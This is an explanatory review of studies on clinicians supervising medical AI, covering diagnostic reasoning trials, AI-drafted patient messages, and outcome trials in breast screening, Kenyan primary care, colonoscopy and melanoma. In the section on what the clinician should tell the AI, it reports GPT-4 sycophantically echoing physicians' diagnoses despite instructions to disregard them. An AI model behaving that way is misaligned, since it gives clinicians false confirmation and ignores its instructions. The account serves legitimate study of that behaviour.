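Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were right most often, 12.2 percentage points more than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more than those who saw an answer with almost no explanation. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists.

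Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the nearly bare answer, so the reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making them more willing to accept correct ones. Some of the benefit may also have come from GPT-4 solving one more case when it reasoned step by step. The advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, but it remained significant in a statistical model that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness.

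The result for the list is more surprising, because doctors are trained to draw up such lists. GPT-4 put the right diagnosis first in 13 of the 20 cases and lower down in three more, so the list included the right diagnosis more often than the single answer did. Yet the radiologists who saw the list were the most likely to follow a wrong first choice. The researchers suggest that five options look complete, so radiologists stop thinking of a sixth. This may be true, but it doesn't explain why they so often picked the first of the five.

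### Learning when to trust the AI

A clinician can't learn which explanations to trust unless she finds out which answers were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and found that participants mostly had no chance to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only ten papers had any condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

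The re-analysis compared people working with AI to whichever of the two did better alone. When people saw explanations but got no feedback, the pair did worse (g = −0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they got both, the pair did slightly better (g = 0.30, 95% credible interval −0.18 to 0.48), but the interval includes zero, so there may have been no gain.

These results are correlational because none of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Only 24 of the 370 effect sizes came from conditions with both explanations and feedback. The experiments with feedback may have used tasks that suited people better, although the pattern held when the researchers adjusted for other features of the studies. It is also unclear what people learned. In three studies with case-by-case data, participants learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided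 they had informative signals. That brings them closer to the AI's level, but to outperform it they would have to learn when it is wrong.

None of this research was specifically about clinicians. Jackson and colleagues found no study that gave clinicians feedback on their performance with AI, and only one of the 45 studies they reviewed followed clinicians over time.

Berger, Burton and colleagues note that people learn badly from feedback that is noisy or late, and much of the feedback in medicine is both. A radiologist who calls a spot a scar may wait years to learn that it was cancer, and by then the patient may have moved to another hospital. Treatment also makes it harder to tell whether a diagnosis was right. If a doctor prescribes antibiotics for suspected pneumonia and the patient recovers, the drug may have worked, or the patient may have had a virus that cleared up by itself.

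Clinicians can draw the wrong conclusion from the feedback they do receive. The program described earlier raises 95 false alarms and misses five cancers in 1,000 scans. If only the flagged patients have further tests, the radiologist soon hears about the false alarms but may never hear about the missed cancers. She could easily conclude that the program is too cautious and start dismissing its flags, when she might do more good by looking more closely at the scans it clears.

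Hospitals could correct some of this by telling radiologists the eventual diagnosis whenever they had disagreed with the software. That would still be slow, and it would miss errors that the radiologist and the software shared. Radiologists could get feedback faster by regularly practising on old scans with known outcomes and seeing the answer after each one. This would take time away from patients, so a hospital should first test whether it improves the correction rate.

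### Who should give an opinion first?

The trial by Everett and colleagues directly tested how a physician and a language model might exchange assessments. It reused the six cases and the scoring from the first GPT-4 trial on diagnosis, in which access to GPT-4 closed only about 11% of the gap between physicians' unaided score and GPT-4's own. This time, the researchers replaced the ordinary chatbot with a version of GPT-4 that followed a fixed routine, which they set through detailed instructions rather than further training.

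The trial included 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour and pasted the cases into the system. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group read GPT-4's analysis before giving their own. The 43 in the AI-second group first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and reference works. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read GPT-4's analysis, and kept or revised their answers.

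The system also produced a table combining both views. It listed each diagnosis, marked whether it came from the physician, the AI or both, and gave a short critique. The AI-second group was supposed to see the table automatically, while the AI-first group could ask for it. Both groups could then question the AI about anything in the analysis.

Physicians scored 85% on average when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for physicians using only conventional resources. The gains were 9.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15) and 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6). GPT-4 alone scored 87% in the main analysis, or 90% according to the paper's summary, and neither AI-assisted group differed significantly from it. Using the 87% figure, the AI-first group closed 83% of the gap between conventional resources and GPT-4 alone, and the AI-second group closed 58%.

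This is a large improvement on 11%, and the researchers credit the tailored system. But only 8% of these physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. A member of the research team also demonstrated the system at the start of each session and showed everyone how to paste in the whole case, while physicians in the earlier trial typed whatever they liked. No group used an ordinary chatbot under the new conditions, so we can't tell how much the synthesis contributed.

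The 75% baseline comes from the AI-second group's own first answers, so some of that group's improvement may have come from taking a second look at the case, which might have helped even without AI. The finding that the physicians were "not statistically different" from GPT-4 is weak evidence that they matched it, because the researchers scored only 30 GPT-4 answers to six cases.

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (−1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was large enough to detect only differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). One study in the review by Jackson and colleagues similarly found that clinicians did better when they saw the AI's advice before making their own assessment.

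These results don't show which order is better for catching the AI's errors, because physicians would also have scored higher if they had just followed GPT-4 more closely. Advice that helps overall can also do harm in individual cases. In the AI-second group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the AI's analysis but fell in 12.

### What should the clinician tell the AI?

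If the physician goes first, her opinion can influence the AI's. In the trial mentioned earlier, GPT-4 repeated the clinician's diagnoses far more often when it answered second. It also recommended all the same next steps more often, in 52% of sampled cases instead of 24%. This happened even though the model was instructed to disregard the physician's answers.

Everett and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which may come from training that rewards answers people like. A second opinion that echoes the first could be worse than none, because it makes the physician more confident without giving her any new information. To keep the two opinions independent, the software could store the physician's answer, run the AI on the case alone and only then compare the answers.

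The AI still needs facts and corrections from the clinician. One participant pointed out that GPT-4 had described a patient as having a fever when the vignette gave a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold. GPT-4 immediately agreed and corrected itself. That was the right response, but a model that agrees so readily might also accept a wrong correction.

A correction in one conversation normally doesn't help the next patient unless developers collect it and change the system. Some hospitals have done this with software that drafts replies to patients' messages. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a study of 75 health professionals in New York, the share of drafts that staff used rose from 12% to 20% after developers refined the model's instructions.

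Clinicians' ratings are a less reliable guide to safety. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which clinicians gave drafts a thumbs up or down. New instructions for the model led to fewer thumbs down, but clinicians didn't use the drafts more. A doctor who doesn't notice that a draft overlooks a blood clot may well give it a thumbs up, so developers who rely on ratings could end up with drafts that doctors like better but are no safer.

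### AI-drafted messages to patients

Many patients in the US can write to their doctors through a patient portal, a secure website or app linked to their medical record. Hu and colleagues report that message volume rose by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high. At more than 100 health systems, a language model now drafts replies, and a clinician decides whether to send, edit or ignore each draft. This is human-in-the-loop AI in the strict sense, so the patient's safety depends on how carefully the clinician reads each draft.

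Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulation described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained significant errors. One draft had a typo in a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two were more alarming, as one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot and the other mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

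In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed four AI-generated drafts that contained errors. On average they left two-thirds of the faulty drafts uncorrected, and at least 13 doctors missed each error. Between 35% and 45% of doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits, so some of the others must have edited a draft and still left the error in. Only one doctor corrected all four. Even so, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

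These percentages are rough because they are based on only 20 doctors and four errors. Doctors also seem to be more selective in real clinics. The New York staff used only 19.4% of drafts, and Hu and colleagues review a study of live use in which 2.6% of drafts were sent with little or no editing. Clinicians may also pick the better drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used a language model to check drafts for errors and found 0.69 errors per draft overall, but 0.27 in those that clinicians used. That is still more than one error for every four drafts used, though some were presumably minor.

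Discarding bad drafts takes time. The New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never received a response, which gave staff more text to review. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 portal conversations, in which AI drafts were often too long and skipped the follow-up questions a doctor would ask. In another study that Hu and colleagues review, drafts saved no measurable time, but staff still reported less exhaustion.

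The two most dangerous drafts in Biro and colleagues' simulation failed to say that the patient's symptoms were urgent. Omissions are hard to catch because a doctor can check every sentence of a draft and find nothing false. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* points out that she has to go beyond the patient's question and work through her own checklist, which busy clinicians rarely have time to do. A simple precaution would be to hide the draft until she has marked the patient's message as urgent or routine. This is a limited form of judging before seeing the AI's output, which did not help in the heart-sound experiment, so a hospital should test it before relying on it.

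### What do patients want to be told?

Patients can't easily tell whether AI wrote a message, so anyone who thinks they should know has to disclose it. In one experiment that Hu and colleagues review, 392 people identified the author correctly about 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The same review summarises a survey experiment by Cavalier and colleagues (2025) on telling patients about AI use. Its 1,455 respondents, drawn from a patient advisory committee, read replies to three invented messages of low, medium and high seriousness. They preferred AI drafts that doctors had lightly edited to replies that doctors had written themselves, whether or not they knew about the AI. Their satisfaction fell slightly when they learned that AI was involved, and they preferred the shortest disclosure statement.

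People who join advisory committees are probably more engaged than most patients, and nobody's health depended on these messages. Still, the results suggest that a short notice would cost a hospital very little goodwill. They also suggest that a hospital concerned only with satisfaction scores would say nothing, which is a reason not to leave the decision to each hospital. (Disclosure laws are a separate question.)

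A short notice also has to be accurate. "Your doctor used AI to help write this message" is true whenever a doctor sends an AI draft, but "Your doctor has reviewed this message" implies a check that may not have happened, if doctors in practice behave at all like those who sent faulty drafts without editing them.

Patients may want to know more when AI has contributed to a diagnosis. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, by Salloch and Eriksen, cites research in which patients cared less about explanations of medical AI than professionals assumed, especially when better explanations would mean lower accuracy. Salloch and Eriksen object that this research treats an explanation as one fixed thing. A patient may want to know that the software's designers set it to avoid missing disease, even though this causes more false alarms, but she doesn't need a causal account of how it processed her scan.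 In the earlier example, telling a patient with a flagged scan that about two-thirds of flagged patients don't have cancer would be more useful to her than showing her a heat map.

### Patients as "fellow workers"

Salloch and Eriksen also want patients to help interpret the AI's output. They draw on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant, in which people reason well only if they treat one another as "fellow workers" whose objections might be right. The usual model is shared decision-making, in which the doctor explains the options and the patient says what she prefers. They think she can also contribute knowledge and criticism. For example, some US software predicts a patient's risk of misusing opioids, and a doctor who believes a high score over the patient's own account may not give her the pain relief she needs.

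They expect this to reduce automation bias. A doctor who knows that her patient may ask why she agrees with the software has to find a reason of her own, and she may discover that she doesn't have one. They cite research showing that people reason more carefully when they know they will have to justify themselves but not what kind of reasons they will need. Patients and clinicians could also tell designers what they find confusing. For instance, when a clinician testing one tool doubted that patients could understand "uncertainty", the designers could have asked patients.

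Salloch and Eriksen answer three objections to their proposal. The first is that it demands too much, since some patients are too ill or confused to take part. They reply that doctors can adapt the ideal to the circumstances, and that parts of it already exist in practice. They accept the second objection, that the proposal is vague, but say that a screening visit and a discussion about surgery need different arrangements. To the third, that the proposal makes patients responsible for catching the doctor's mistakes, they reply that inviting patients to give and hear reasons doesn't make them liable for the outcome.

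These replies are reasonable, but the claim about automation bias has a more serious problem. Salloch and Eriksen report that attempts to make clinicians more accountable have done little to reduce this bias. They believe a conversation with a patient would put a different, more dynamic pressure on the doctor. That is possible, but they cite no experiment that tested it. The idea would also be hard to apply to portal messages, because a parent who reads that her child has a stomach bug may not know that AI drafted the message or that there is anything to question.

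The stronger part of their case is that patients have information the software lacks. The radiologist needed a referral letter to learn about the tuberculosis, but the patient could have told her. Researchers could test the rest of the argument quite cheaply by giving half the patients in a clinic a few questions to ask, such as "What else could this be?", and counting how many of the AI's errors the doctors corrected in each group.

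## Does supervised AI improve care for real patients?

Even if doctors corrected every error an AI made, their patients would not necessarily be healthier. A better reading of a scan or symptoms helps a patient only if it leads to a different decision, such as ordering a biopsy or changing a drug, and that decision improves the course of the illness.

In a hypothetical example, suppose clinicians misdiagnose 200 of 1,000 patients with coughs, fevers or stomach aches, and an AI reduces this to 150. Of the 50 additional patients correctly diagnosed, 20 would have received the same treatment anyway. Another 27 would have recovered within two weeks on the wrong treatment, as people with minor illnesses usually do. The AI has reduced misdiagnoses by a quarter, but only three of the 1,000 patients are better off.

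Studies of supervised AI in real patients have measured results at different points along this chain. Studies of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, compared diagnoses with biopsies. Colonoscopy trials counted the growths that doctors found. In a Boston study of a chatbot called AMIE, physicians graded treatment plans. Only a Swedish trial of breast screening and a Kenyan trial in primary care used what happened to patients afterwards as their main result.

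### Breast screening in Sweden

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this with a system in which AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with higher scores. Breast radiologists are in short supply, as Lund University points out, so a system that needs fewer readings would be useful even if it found no more cancers.

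The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one system or the other in 2021 and 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result, the rate of interval cancers. These are breast cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

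| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers at stage T2 or above (larger tumours) | 38 | 48 |

The trial had a non-inferiority design, meaning the researchers wanted to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than the old system. They set the limit at 20% more interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. Since 18% is just inside the limit, AI-supported screening passed.

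It passed by a small margin. The rates correspond to roughly 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. With so few cancers, even if the two rates had been exactly equal, the confidence interval would have included a rate more than 30% higher with AI. The trial didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The oncology website ecancer reported the 12% difference as a reduction found by the trial, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The lower numbers of invasive and large tumours are encouraging, but each could also be chance, and they overlap because one tumour can be both.

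The statistical evidence for a gain in sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031), but the gain is harder to interpret. In screening, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises when radiologists find more cancers, even if just as many appear afterwards. The published rates imply that AI-supported screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard screening about 5.0. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports a consistent figure from an earlier MASAI paper, a 29% increase in detection.

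Screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 in the period that followed. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and those women may have benefited from earlier treatment. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so those women had treatment they didn't need. To tell how many cancers were of each kind, researchers would have to see whether the AI group has fewer cancers in later screening rounds. Finding out whether fewer women die would take many more years.

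The reduction in workload is much clearer. According to ICT&health, an interim analysis published in 2023 found that AI reduced the amount of reading radiologists did by 44%. If every mammogram would otherwise be read twice, this means about 12% of the women in the AI group had two readings and the rest had one.

In MASAI, a large trial, supervised AI did about as well as standard care with much less work. This is good evidence for a division of labour in which AI decides how many radiologists look at a mammogram and the radiologists decide what to do about it. But a radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial can't show that supervision was the reason for this result, or what would have happened if nobody had read the low-scoring mammograms. It also can't separate the effect of the risk scores from the effect of the marks on the images.

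### An AI that checks clinicians in Kenya

In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care. Michigan Public (2026) describes one of them, Njeri, who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect. She said she would have missed it on any other day and credited an AI tool that double-checks her work. A specialist confirmed the defect.

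*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool called AI Consult at 16 clinics of Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. While a clinical officer types her notes, GPT-4o, a language model now well behind the best, reads them and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice. She can accept, change or ignore the advice. This is human-in-the-loop AI in the strict sense, but the clinician judges first and the AI then looks for her mistakes, which reverses the usual order.

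The researchers randomised clinicians instead of patients, because someone who had learned from the AI with one patient would likely apply that knowledge to the next. Between April and July 2025, 52 clinicians worked with AI Consult and 51 without it, and together they saw 9,691 enrolled patients. Research assistants phoned the patients after three and 14 days without knowing which group each patient was in. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered harm, for instance from a missed diagnosis. Pairs of family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failures.

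Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). But after adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the difference was not statistically significant.

The raw rates favour the comparison group, but the adjusted odds favour the AI group. The paper doesn't discuss this, but the likely reason is that the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the comparison group's, while another, Pipeline, supplied 2% and 13%. If patients at Zimmerman tend to do worse whoever treats them, the raw comparison makes AI look worse than it is. Adjusting for this is sensible, and the estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics.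 Still, the result deserves less confidence because its direction depends on the adjustment.

The researchers estimate that AI prevented about five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. This result is compatible with no benefit or with a modest one that would matter a great deal across a whole country. They designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which was ambitious for a tool that gives advice. Reliably detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would need more than 30,000 patients.

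AI Consult seemed to improve the clinicians' work. In a sample of 2,000 consultations, the odds that experts rated the recorded diagnosis as appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI (1.28 to 2.36), and the odds for treatment plans were 1.71 times as high (1.25 to 2.34). But the experts were rating what clinicians had written, and the software let clinicians copy its suggestions into their notes, so the notes could have improved without any change in the care patients received.

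When the researchers looked at specific actions, they found no clear improvement in how often clinicians with AI used antibiotics correctly in patients with a fever, diagnosed high blood pressure or referred malnourished children to a nutritionist. Some of these comparisons were small (the one on antibiotics had only 315 patients), so they are weak evidence that nothing changed. Spending on antibiotics did fall by 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents it cost to run the language model.

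The responses to red alerts suggest that good advice didn't lead to better outcomes partly because clinicians often didn't follow it fully. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged 92% of the advice to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Because so little of the advice was bad, most of the unjustified choices must have involved good advice that clinicians ignored or followed only in part.

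This resembles the experiment in which cardiologists kept missing severe valve disease that the AI had correctly marked. It suggests that human oversight can block some of the AI's benefit as well as some of its harm. The experts may have been too harsh, because a clinical officer may have had reasons she didn't record, such as a family that couldn't pay for a test. Even so, it would be surprising if 72% of these decisions had good unrecorded reasons.

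An earlier study at Penda Health, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025), reported more impressive results. Across about 40,000 visits, clinicians with an almost identical tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. All the clinicians surveyed said that the tool improved their care, and 75% called the effect substantial. Penda Health had encouraged clinicians to use it, whereas the later trial gave them no extra incentive. The two studies agree fairly well about the quality of clinicians' work, but the earlier study's main results are error rates, and the later trial shows that fewer errors don't guarantee a detectable difference in how patients fare.

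The 14-day outcome could also miss real benefits. If Njeri had sent the infant home, the boy might have seemed well two weeks later, and the trial would probably have counted his treatment as a success. A longer follow-up would catch more cases like this, but it would cost more, and the effect of one consultation would be harder to detect as other influences on the child's health accumulated.

The trial is reassuring only about common harms. Six patients died and 27 went to hospital, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the AI. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* and the paper's abstract both call the tool safe, but the paper's discussion warns that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms. Two authors hold stock options in Penda Health, and OpenAI gave the company computing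 credits and technical advice. These interests are less worrying because the trial's main result was negative.

### A diagnostic chatbot in Boston

AMIE is a Google system that interviews patients by text and suggests possible diagnoses. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried it with 100 adults who had urgent care appointments at a primary care clinic. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the appointment. The clinician at the appointment could read the conversation and a summary.

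A physician watched every chat live by video call, through the patient's shared screen. She had to stop the chat if she saw a risk that the patient would harm themselves or others, if the AI caused serious distress, if she saw a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end the session. Afterwards she spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes. Nobody approved AMIE's messages before they reached the patient, so this physician was on the loop, whereas the clinician at the appointment was in the loop because no treatment went ahead without her.

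The supervisors didn't stop any of the 100 conversations, but they commented on three. In one they asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, in another they explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and in the third they corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming. The first two comments were about urgency, which the most dangerous drafts in the portal-message simulation left out.

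None of the 100 conversations had to be stopped, but a sample that small can't rule out a rate as high as 3%. At that rate, researchers would still see no stops in 100 conversations about one time in 20. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 3% of those would be more than 40. The patients were also unusually low-risk. Clinic staff had already decided that they did not need emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant women and people with mental health complaints. Nobody in the study turned out to need emergency care, so the study did not test whether AMIE would recognise such a patient.

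We also can't tell from the study how good the supervisors were. Nobody planted errors in the conversations, so we can't calculate what share of errors they corrected. Supervision took a lot of clinicians' time, since each patient needed one physician to watch the chat and another clinician for the appointment. A clinic that adopted AMIE to save time would have to supervise it less closely, and we can't tell from this study how much less would be safe.

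AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, taken from the patient's records eight weeks later, in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Physicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and the safety of its treatment plans about as highly as the clinicians', but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. AMIE's plans were only for research, and neither patients nor clinicians saw them.

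Most of the clinicians had read AMIE's conversation, and they could also examine the patient and open the medical record, so this was not a direct contest between AI and clinicians. No group of patients saw a clinician without AMIE, so the study can't show whether AMIE improved anyone's diagnosis. About half of the final diagnoses were also based on a clinician's judgement, with no test to confirm them. If AMIE's list influenced that judgement, AMIE's accuracy will look higher than it was.

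This feasibility study was meant to find out whether a larger trial is practical and reasonably safe, and it did. Of the 114 patients who began, 100 finished. Clinicians who had read the conversation called it helpful in 75% of their survey answers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study and many of its authors work for Google, so an independent trial with a comparison group would be particularly valuable.

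### Colonoscopy

AI that points out adenomas during colonoscopy has been tested in far more randomised trials. The endoscopist still decides what to remove. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* summarises a 2024 analysis by Soleymanjahi and colleagues, who pooled 44 trials. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. In some trials, each patient had two examinations in a row, so the second could find adenomas missed in the first. In those trials, AI reduced the share of missed adenomas from 35.3% to 16.1%.

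The effect depends on the product and the hospital. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 systems using 48 trials with 38,986 patients. The three systems with the best support raised the detection rate by a relative 15% to 26%. But one of the trials in its table, *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* (Maas and colleagues, 2024), found almost no difference when experienced endoscopists at seven hospitals used AI on a typical mix of patients (38.4% with AI and 37.7% without).

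Finding adenomas matters because removing them can prevent cancer. Shinozaki and colleagues cite research in which each extra percentage point in the detection rate was associated with 3% fewer cancers diagnosed between examinations. An eight-point rise probably prevents less than the fifth of those cancers that this figure implies. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that AI raised the detection of advanced growths, the ones most likely to be or become cancer, only from 11.5% to 12.7% of patients. An endoscopist would have to examine about 12 or 13 people with AI to find one more patient with an adenoma, but about 83 to find one more with an advanced growth.

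Most of the extra adenomas are therefore the less dangerous kind. Removing them may still prevent a few cancers, but it takes time and can lead to more follow-up examinations. According to the same review, current clinical guidance recommends neither for nor against routine use, because evidence on the outcomes that matter most to patients is so uncertain. These trials weren't designed to resolve that uncertainty, and they don't measure whether endoscopists become less skilled at working without AI.

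### Melanoma

Evidence on skin cancer is even further from showing whether care improves. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 studies in which dermatologists or AI assessed magnified images of real patients' skin. Laboratory examination of the tissue confirmed the melanomas. AI and dermatologists performed about equally well. But nine of the studies included only patients selected because a lesion looked suspicious or was of a particular type, so we don't know how well either would assess the many harmless moles that dermatologists routinely see.

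Only one study in the pooled results, by Winkler and colleagues (2023), measured how well dermatologists did with AI, and it compared them with dermatologists alone and AI alone. It included 22 dermatologists and 38 melanomas. Later accounts disagree about the sensitivity of dermatologists with AI. Practical Dermatology (2026) gives 91.9%, while another review, *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, gives 100%. With 38 melanomas, the difference amounts to about three missed cancers. Both accounts give a specificity of 83.7%. Whichever sensitivity figure is right, one small study of accuracy can't support a claim that supervised AI saves lives.

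### Did patients benefit?

| Study | What the clinician did | Furthest outcome measured | Result | Group with AI alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Read every mammogram, alone or with a colleague | Cancers that appeared after screening | Not worse, with more cancers found and 44% less reading | No |
| Kenyan trial | Made every decision, with AI comments | Treatment failure within 14 days | No significant difference, but better notes and plans | No |
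| AMIE study | Watched the chat, then another clinician saw the patient | Safety stops and graded plans | No stops, but no comparison group | AMIE's plans were graded but never used |
| Colonoscopy trials | Examined the patient and chose what to remove | Growths found | More adenomas on average, few of them advanced | No |
| Melanoma studies | Diagnosed the lesion, nearly always without AI | Accuracy | AI and dermatologists similar | Yes, in five studies, for accuracy only |

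None of these studies has shown that supervised AI makes patients healthier. MASAI comes closest, because finding more cancers at screening probably benefited some women, and the interval cancer results give some assurance that AI-supported screening didn't miss more cancers. The Kenyan and colonoscopy trials found improvements in the process of care, but when the researchers in Kenya looked for a benefit to patients, they couldn't confirm one. That doesn't make the Kenyan tool worse than the colonoscopy software, since most of the colonoscopy trials would also have been far too small if researchers had tried to count cancers over several years.

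The results were clearest where AI helped a clinician spot an abnormality and the next step followed almost automatically. A radiologist who sees a tumour recalls the woman, and an endoscopist who sees an adenoma usually removes it. In primary care, a clinician who receives good advice still has to believe it, the patient has to take the medicine, and most patients recover anyway. Very few studies support this pattern, but it would explain why improvements in written diagnoses, including those in the vignette trials, might not reliably predict what happens in a clinic.

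No randomised trial here compared supervised AI with the same AI unsupervised, so these trials cannot show whether patients would do worse without the supervision. An AI that scores higher than doctors on diagnosis may also not improve patients' health, which weakens the case for removing clinicians.

In breast screening, a direct test would randomly assign low-scoring mammograms to be read by one radiologist or none, then count the interval cancers in each group. If the two systems were equally good, a trial with MASAI's 20% limit would need more than half a million women to have a good chance of showing it.

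## How is the work divided between the AI and the clinician?

In the MASAI trial, an AI risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read a mammogram. Someone had to choose the cut-off before the trial began, and that choice affected every woman in the AI group. Clinicians who guide an AI make many such choices, each of which determines how thousands of cases are handled.

Dividing the work begins with deciding what the software should predict. Suppose a hospital wants to train a program to find lung cancer. It could ask radiologists to label old scans as suspicious or clear, which takes a few weeks. Or it could find out which patients had a confirmed cancer within two years, which takes longer and leaves out patients who moved away. The radiologists' labels would train the program to imitate radiologists, including their mistakes. A radiologist who later supervises the program would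 then tend to miss the same cancers it does, so a poor choice of labels can weaken supervision.

Thresholds often need changing once the software is in use. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik et al., 2026) describes an AI coach that people in therapy can talk to between sessions. A second language model checks their messages for signs of danger. Clinicians reviewing conversations noticed that this safety model was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services, so the company adjusted the model's thresholds. Scult and colleagues say this reduced needless interruptions without making the system worse at detecting real danger, though they give no figures for either.

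Clinicians also decide what the AI may not do. The coach's instructions forbid it to diagnose, recommend medicines, change a treatment plan or handle a crisis. But a language model can fail to follow its instructions, so the company has to keep testing whether the coach follows them. Limits enforced by ordinary program code are more dependable.

### UpDoc and limits set in advance

UpDoc is an app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to inject. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, which damages the body over years, while too much can push it dangerously low within hours. Doctors therefore usually start with a small dose and adjust it in steps. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025, and the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025) lists it as a drug dose calculator.

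According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting the dose and the target range for blood glucose. The clinician also sets safety protocols for readings that are too high or too low. The patient then reports readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, or connects a glucose meter, and the software calculates the dose.

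For example, with invented numbers, a doctor might start a patient on 10 units a night and set a target of 80 to 130 mg/dL for pre-breakfast glucose. She sets the app to add 2 units whenever the three-day average is above the target, to subtract 4 units after any reading below 70, and never to go above 40 units. If the patient's average is 170 after three days, the app applies her rule and raises the dose to 12 units without needing her approval for that change. If the patient reaches 40 units and the average is still too high, the app can't raise the dose, and the doctor has to decide what to do.

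Approval in advance is more meaningful here than it would be for most AI. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that a language model handles UpDoc's conversations, while a locked, deterministic algorithm calculates the dose. The same inputs always produce the same dose, so the doctor could work out beforehand what the app would recommend for any set of readings. She couldn't do that with a neural network that reads scans. The conversation is harder to predict. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the software records 150, a good rule will produce the wrong dose.

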